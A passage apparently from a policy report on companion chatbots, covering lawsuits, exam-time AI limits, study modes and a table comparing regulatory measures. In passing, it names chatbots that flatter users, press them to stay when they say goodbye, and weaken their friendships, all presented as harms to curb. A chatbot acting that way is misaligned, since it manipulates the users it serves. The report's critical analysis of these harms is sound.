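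Such a case depends heavily on whether the company told the truth. A company that warned that its chatbot might weaken users' friendships could have a good defence even if the chatbot kept weakening them. SB 243 already requires companies to warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. A settlement also binds only the company that signs it, which is why Meta promptly urged its competitors to adopt similar safety measures after agreeing to new ones in an $18 billion settlement in August.

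None of the twelve state laws imposes a tax or fee on chatbot use. Lawsuits are the closest equivalent, but they are poorly targeted because the amount companies pay depends on which harms are recorded in a chat transcript.

### Schools and workplaces

Hardly any of these laws mention deskilling. Schools and employers are better placed to address it because they decide when people work without AI. During China's university entrance exams in June 2025, several AI companies switched off photo recognition so that candidates couldn't get answers by photographing the questions. That protected the exams for a few days, and exams without AI also give pupils a reason to practise without it.

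Providers can help by changing how their chatbots respond by default. In July 2025 OpenAI added a study mode that asks questions and gives hints, which the high-school trial supports. But pupils can switch it off when homework gets tedious. A school could supply a version that stays in study mode, but pupils would still have the ordinary chatbot on their phones.

Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a simulator with less and less automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, but many lost track of where they were or what to do next. If the same is true of office work, employers should focus practice without AI more on judgement, such as deciding what a contract needs to cover, than on typing it out.

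### The measures side by side

| Measure | Link it acts on | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not a human" notices | Disclosure | Labels did not reduce AI's persuasive effect on 1,601 people | Chatbot users already know |
| Break reminders | Disclosure | A casino pop-up raised the number of sessions that stopped from 5 to 45, out of about 4,200 | Three hours is far longer than most people's use |
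| Crisis referrals | Design | No measured effect on users | They miss harm that never becomes a crisis |
| Bans on pressing users to stay | Design | Experiments on goodbyes with 3,300 adults | California's ban covers only children |
| Limits on flattery | Design | Trials on adults lasting up to three weeks | No agreed unit |
| Memory off by default | Design | No detectable effect on wellbeing in the British trial | The trial lasted only a month |
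| Providers' own changes | Design | OpenAI's estimate of 80% fewer bad replies on emotional reliance | The company grades itself and can reverse the change |
| Age checks | Access | Australia's first months with a social media limit | Companies may check badly, and adults must prove their age |
| Recall of companion chatbots | Access | Mostly correlations, with no detectable effect on loneliness in a three-week trial | It removes real support and lacks a standard for return |
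| Private lawsuits | Liability | Settlements on sealed terms | Each claimant must show that the chatbot caused the injury |
| State consumer protection suits | Liability | New Mexico's $942 million case against Meta | An honest warning may be a defence |
| Limits on advertising to children | Price | None yet | Other revenue can still reward longer use |
| Hints and unaided exams | Schools | A randomised trial of a hint-giving tutor | Pupils can open an ordinary chatbot |
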